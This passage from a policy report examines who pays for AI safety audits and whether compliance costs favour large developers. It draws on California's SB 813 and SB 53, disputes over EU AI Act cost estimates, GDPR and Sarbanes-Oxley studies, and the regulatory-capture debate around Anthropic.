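In California, the audited company still pays, but the state has added conditions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. A state agency must publish the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028, but the law sets no date for designating the first one.

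*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets a verifier accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Verifiers must report changes in their funding every year, and the state must set procedures for suspending those with conflicts of interest. Companies don't have to hire a verifier. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

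The ban on result-based fees stops developers from offering a bonus for passing, the crudest form of influence. The prospect of repeat business, which mattered in the model above, can still influence verifiers because the developer chooses the verifier and can choose another next year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make audits compulsory for the largest developers but, according to AI Frontiers, would typically also let them choose and pay their auditors. Making such audits compulsory increases demand for auditors, including lenient ones.

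### Who bears the cost in the end

The party that pays for assurance may pass the cost on. A $600,000 audit costs a developer the same however many customers it has, so the audit doesn't change which price earns the most profit, and shareholders bear the cost at first. Customers may pay later if such expenses discourage new competitors and prices fall more slowly. A cost that rises with use, such as paying a pharmacist to check every thousandth answer, is more likely to raise prices right away.

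Taxpayers fund part of the philanthropy too. A US donor who deducts a gift at a rate of 35% gives up 65 cents of each dollar, and the Treasury loses the other 35 cents.

When nobody pays for assurance, the people harmed by undetected failures bear the loss. They usually have no say in the decision and may not even be customers. Liability, the legal duty to compensate them, shifts some of that loss back to the developer. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold for the dosing assistant prevented 0.9 deaths a year, and confirming that improvement with automated grading cost $300,000. If courts made the developer pay $10 million for one death in three, the stricter threshold would save it $3 million a year, a good reason to pay for the tests. If only one death in 50 led to a payment, the saving would be $180,000 a year. The tests would then take 20 months to pay off, longer than most models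 stay in service.

Few people harmed by an AI system may be able to prove that it caused their injury, and a bankrupt company cannot compensate everyone. Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for problems, since a record of a known flaw can help a victim in court. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith auditing, provided that the protection does not leave victims without a remedy.

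A law that gave certified companies immunity from lawsuits would move the cost of a wrong certificate to the victims. An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers that met an accredited body's standards from lawsuits over harm, according to AI Frontiers. Under the signed version, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. A developer can cite the audit it paid for, but the victim can respond that the developer chose the auditor.

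## Economic studies of whether assurance costs favor large companies

A large developer that pays for its own tests can spread the expense over more customers than a small one can. Supporting a claimed failure rate below one in a million takes about three million tests whether the product has a thousand users or a billion. Assurance is therefore largely a fixed cost, and strict requirements could weaken small companies or keep new ones out of the market. Economists have measured this kind of effect in privacy, accounting and medicine, but for AI there are mostly forecasts.

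### A model of testing as a fixed cost

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how large the disadvantage could be. Let c be the cost of one test, N the number of times customers use the product, and H the harm from one failure, in dollars. By the rule of three, a company that wants to support a failure probability p at 95% confidence spends about kc/p on tests, with k about 3. Its customers can expect harm of pNH. The total cost is

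kc/p + pNH

Stricter testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at

p = √(kc / NH)

Suppose that a test costs $10, as it does with a pharmacist as grader, and that a failure does $1,000 of harm.

| | Large company | Small company | Small company held to the large company's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |
| Failure probability | 5.5 in a million | 1.7 in 10,000 | 5.5 in a million |
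| Cost of testing | $5.5 million | $173,000 | $5.5 million |
| Testing cost per use | Half a cent | 17 cents | About $5.50 |
| Expected harm | $5.5 million | $173,000 | $5,500 |

If each company chooses its own cheapest p, the small company pays about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) as much per use as the large one. Under a uniform standard, it pays 1,000 times as much per use and spends an extra $5.3 million to prevent $168,000 of harm. Cheaper tests would relieve most of this burden. At one cent per test, the small company could meet the large company's standard of 5.5 in a million for about $5,500, or half a cent per use.

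The model treats the bound as the true failure rate, although the true rate for a system that passes is usually lower. It also assumes that every system passes. A company whose system fails has to repair it and test again, which a large company can more easily afford.

Customers may also object to the result. At each company's cheapest p, a patient faces an expected harm of 17 cents per use from the small company's product and half a cent from the large company's. Few patients would accept 32 times the risk to use a small company's product.

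The case for a looser standard also depends on harm growing with the number of customers, which is reasonable for wrong doses. But a terrorist who wants help with a weapon can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, even if few other people use it. If the expected harm is the same for both companies, the cheapest p is also the same, and the small company pays a thousand times as much per use.

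### The dispute over the EU AI Act's costs

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess students. The best-known estimate of the Act's cost is in Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller also warned that a small or midsized company using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

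The research institute CEPS, which had supplied the underlying numbers in a study for the European Commission, objected to this use of them. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS wrote that the think tank seems to have taken an estimate that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system and applied it to all AI investment. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which by the same arithmetic would reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion. Even for those systems, the full 17% applied only to companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

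The €400,000 was probably the sum of two other CEPS figures, the high estimate of €330,000 for setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing and checking products) and €71,400 a year for maintaining it. The low estimate for setup was €193,000. Commission staff said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that their own assessment left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. Mueller replied that the debate depended on how many systems would count as high-risk.

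CEPS makes the more convincing argument about the total cost. But the fixed cost matters more for competition, and the corrections may widen the gap between companies in that part. A medical device manufacturer probably already has a quality management system, while a five-person startup probably doesn't. CEPS also notes that a company's later products cost less once the system exists, which helps companies with many products. The full €401,400 would be 40% of first-year sales for a newcomer with €1 million in revenue, compared with 0.04% for a company with €1 billion.

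Small companies may also pay more for the same work. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they have to hire consultants or build expertise from scratch, while larger companies can afford compliance teams.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats the disputed figures of 17% and €400,000, and The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* has the old total in its title. The article also cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, an industry group, that puts the annual cost at €300,000. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites an estimate that tripling compliance costs could turn a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. If nothing else changed, that 20-point drop would mean the startup was already spending a tenth of its revenue on compliance, which can't be typical of all startups.

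### Concentration after Europe's privacy law

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018, so economists could compare markets before and after. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that websites rely on for advertising, hosting and audience measurement. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

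One week after enforcement began, sites used 15% fewer vendors, and concentration in the vendor market had risen by 17%. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6.3% higher. The rebound is hard to interpret because the industry was growing anyway and regulators did not fine anyone in it until the end of 2020. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found higher concentration.

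The fixed-cost model does not explain this result well. Small vendors lost business because site owners dropped them, perhaps expecting a famous vendor to have a better product or to carry less legal risk. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might also prefer the better-known one for these reasons, even if both had paid for the same tests.

In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) looked at profits instead. They used data on 276,638 companies with patents, all outside the EU, and compared industries that sold a lot to European consumers with those that sold little. Among technology companies, greater exposure to the law was associated with 2.1% lower profits but no fall in sales, which suggests that the law mainly added costs. Most of these costs seem to have been temporary, since the effect was no longer statistically significant from 2019.

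The evidence on company size is mixed. When Frey and Presidente sorted companies by number of employees, the small ones lost about two percentage points more profit than the large ones. When they sorted by assets, only the small companies had a statistically significant loss, and when they sorted by sales, there was no difference. They urge caution because their data contain too few small companies. The working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an average loss of 8% across its whole sample and nearly twice that for small technology companies. The published version found a statistically significant loss only among technology companies, not across its whole sample. Because the results changed this much between versions, they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of AI rules.

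The average cost was also small. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues report in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that the GDPR raised European companies' cost of data by 22% but their total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Some companies may still have faced a heavy burden. Koutroumpis and colleagues found that the British sectors the regulator watched most closely had 12% less entry and 13% more exit than other sectors.

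Johnson (2024), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, reviews this research and concludes that the law harmed smaller companies more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, calling the finding that costs fell on small firms "the robust one". Several studies using different data support this finding, but Frey and Presidente's results are mixed, so that description is only partly justified.

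### Audit rules for public companies

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a closer parallel to AI audits because it makes companies buy an outside check. Managers of every public company have to assess its controls against accounting errors and fraud. An auditor also has to confirm that assessment, except at companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares and at many young companies.

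Audits cost small companies more, relative to revenue, than large ones. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports a 2006 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that companies with a market value of at most $75 million paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion. These fees cover the whole audit, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act explains only part of the gap.

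GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) better isolates the effect of the auditor's check because it follows 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies were preparing for the change. The sample does not represent all public companies, and some companies expect much larger increases. One biotechnology company estimated that its audit fees would double from $500,000 to $1 million and that it would spend another $400,000 internally.

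Internal costs also rise much more slowly than revenue. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consulting company Protiviti in which companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Based on those averages, a company with $2 billion in revenue might spend 0.05% of it, and a company with $20 billion might spend 0.009%.

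The exemption gives investors less protection, but the evidence of harm is mixed. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 4.0% of exempt young companies had to correct a serious error in their accounts each year, compared with 1.5% of the largest companies. The rate for other exempt companies was 2.5%, slightly below the 2.7% for the smallest companies that needed the auditor's check. Inexperience may explain the high rate among young companies better than the missing check.

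A size limit can also discourage growth. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman reported in 2009 that companies below the $75 million limit invested less and paid more cash to shareholders, which would help them stay under it. An exemption may not remove every cost, either. In 2025 testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, accounting researchers described indirect costs of financial regulation that may not depend on a company's size.

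### Drug and device approval

A 1962 law requires American drug companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to 16 a year after it, and blamed the law for most of the decline. Critics replied that some of the drugs that never reached the market would not have worked, and that innovation had slowed in other countries too.

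A 1990 study by Thomas compared the United States with Britain and separated companies by size. Research at small American companies became far less productive under the stricter rules. The largest companies lost little research productivity and gained sales as smaller competitors weakened, the outcome critics of AI regulation fear.

Uncertainty about what the regulator wants can also be a barrier. Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than later applicants. Small companies were less likely to go first. The wait had little to do with how new the technology was, but approvals came faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Frontier AI audits resemble the first application for a new device because developers and auditors are still working out what to test. Agreeing on tests might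 therefore help small developers more than lowering the fee would.

Stricter testing can be worthwhile even if fewer companies enter the market. In 2020, Grennan and Town compared American and European rules for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Europe let companies sell stents sooner and with less evidence. Their model implied that American testing requirements were close to the best balance between better information and lost competition, and that Europe would gain from more testing.

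### When assurance helps a newcomer

For a new frontier developer, the price of an audit is a small part of the cost of entry. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At typical efficiency, reaching that threshold takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A $600,000 audit, the top estimate for AAL-1, would add 0.4% to that cost, and an investigation at METR's minimum estimate of $10 million would add 7%. A company that can afford the training can usually afford either one, so computing costs probably exclude far more entrants than audits do.

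Audit delays could hurt a newcomer more than an established developer, which can keep selling its previous model while it waits. For example, a newcomer with $60 million that spends $5 million a month and has nothing to sell until an audit is finished would use up a quarter of its money during a three-month audit.

A credible certificate can also help an unknown company win customers. Suppose 100 hospitals each want a pharmacist to grade 3,000 tests before they buy the company's dosing assistant. Separate tests would cost $30,000 per hospital, or $3 million in all. If every hospital accepted the same certificate, the company could pay for the tests once. A famous competitor needs the certificate less because hospitals may trust its name.

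Stock markets provide some evidence for this. GAO cites studies in which young companies that used the lighter disclosure rules sold their first shares at larger discounts, which suggests that investors paid less because information was missing. But a certificate has to be reliable to earn investors' trust. Another study that GAO cites found that auditors had warned about weak controls at only 34% of companies whose accounts later proved wrong.

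Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised this threshold from $100 million to address opposition. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which spared large companies too and removed the bill's main source of outside assurance.

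Revenue is easy to verify but is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded company can train a very capable model before it sells anything. India's data protection law instead reserves the heaviest duties for companies that the government designates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this the right way to protect small companies, but notes that the government might use this power for other purposes.

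### Open-weight models and companies that build on others' models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. This makes some claims much harder to support, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies or fix a jailbreak in them. A red team's results on the published version therefore provide little assurance about altered versions. The developer may also earn nothing from copies that other people run, which leaves it less revenue to pay for testing.

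On the other hand, outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, including with methods that require access to its internals. Every user of that version can then use one university's results. Whether an open-weight developer can meet a requirement depends mostly on the claim it has to support. The developer could provide evidence that the published version gives a wrong dose no more often than a stated rate, but it could hardly show that no altered version of a very capable model would help a terrorist. A rule requiring the latter would stop large and small companies alike from releasing the weights of such models.

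Most companies that sell AI products build on a frontier model that someone else trained. If 1,000 of them rely on the same $600,000 audit, it costs $600 per company. The audit can support claims about the shared model, such as how well it resists known jailbreaks, as long as the companies use the audited version and filters. It can't establish how often a medical product recommends dangerous doses, because each company adds its own instructions and has its own mix of patients. Each company would still need to run its own 3,000 tests, at a total cost of $30,000, to support a claim that its product's failure rate is below one in a thousand.

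They may have to repeat those tests whenever the developer replaces the model. With three replacements a year, each company would spend $90,000 and all 1,000 together would spend $90 million, which wouldn't appear in the developer's accounts. The developer could reduce this cost by keeping old versions available for a guaranteed period.

European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Very few small companies will come near that threshold when modifying a frontier model.

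### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. A company can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more. In the model above, a uniform standard costs the large company half a cent per use and the small one about $5.50, so the large company has a motive to support it.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and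 said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. The Decoder notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly. If the bill had offered large developers an obvious advantage, more of them would probably have supported it.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when Sacks warned that a "DMV for AI" would make models wait in long queues for approval. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, and only a handful of companies do it, so the industry has less competition to lose.

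Critics of AI rules can point to a more worrying precedent, the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) notes that this American regulator approved no new major airline in 40 years. But the board controlled routes and fares, while a different agency handled safety. After Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978, many new airlines entered even though they still had to meet the safety rules. The precedent is a strong argument against letting an AI regulator decide how many developers the market needs, but a much weaker one against safety tests.

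An Anthropic investor has raised the concern too. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale warned in September that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favor could create an oligopoly. His Anthropic shares would probably gain from that outcome, so his warning is hard to dismiss as self-interest.

Other critics accuse the companies of wanting rules that are too weak. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked in October 2026 and caused a backlash (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths. Merchant calls it "a bad joke" (2026, *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*). A power that the government could rarely use would not keep many rivals out,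 so this complaint and Sacks's are unlikely to both be right about the same provision. The companies could still benefit from weak rules. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*).

Outsiders can calculate whom a rule burdens, even though they can't verify the companies' motives. SB 53's threshold protects startups but not midsized challengers. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026. A duty that cost $10 million a year would take 0.015% of that, but 1.7% of the revenue of a rival with $600 million. Lawmakers could protect such rivals by funding audits with a levy proportional to revenue.

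### Applying this evidence to AI

Studies of privacy and accounting rules agree more on which companies bear the heavier burden than on how large it is. Their estimates come from markets with thousands of companies. There are too few frontier developers for researchers to determine statistically whether a new rule or the price of computing deterred another company from becoming one.

Enough companies build on frontier models for economists to study them. The AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, but not most marketing software. Economists could compare the number and size of new companies entering each market before and after the high-risk duties apply. Such a study would resemble those of the GDPR and have the same weakness if regulators were slow to enforce the law.

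Even a good study of this kind would measure only the effect of having a rule. Sarbanes-Oxley either requires the auditor's check or does not, and the GDPR sets no acceptable failure rate, so studying them can't show how small companies' disadvantage grows as regulators demand stronger evidence. The FDA's decision to make one main trial the default, instead of two, may provide a better test. Small drug companies often sell or license their discoveries to larger ones that can pay for trials. If more small companies now bring drugs to market themselves, the second trial had probably helped hold them back.
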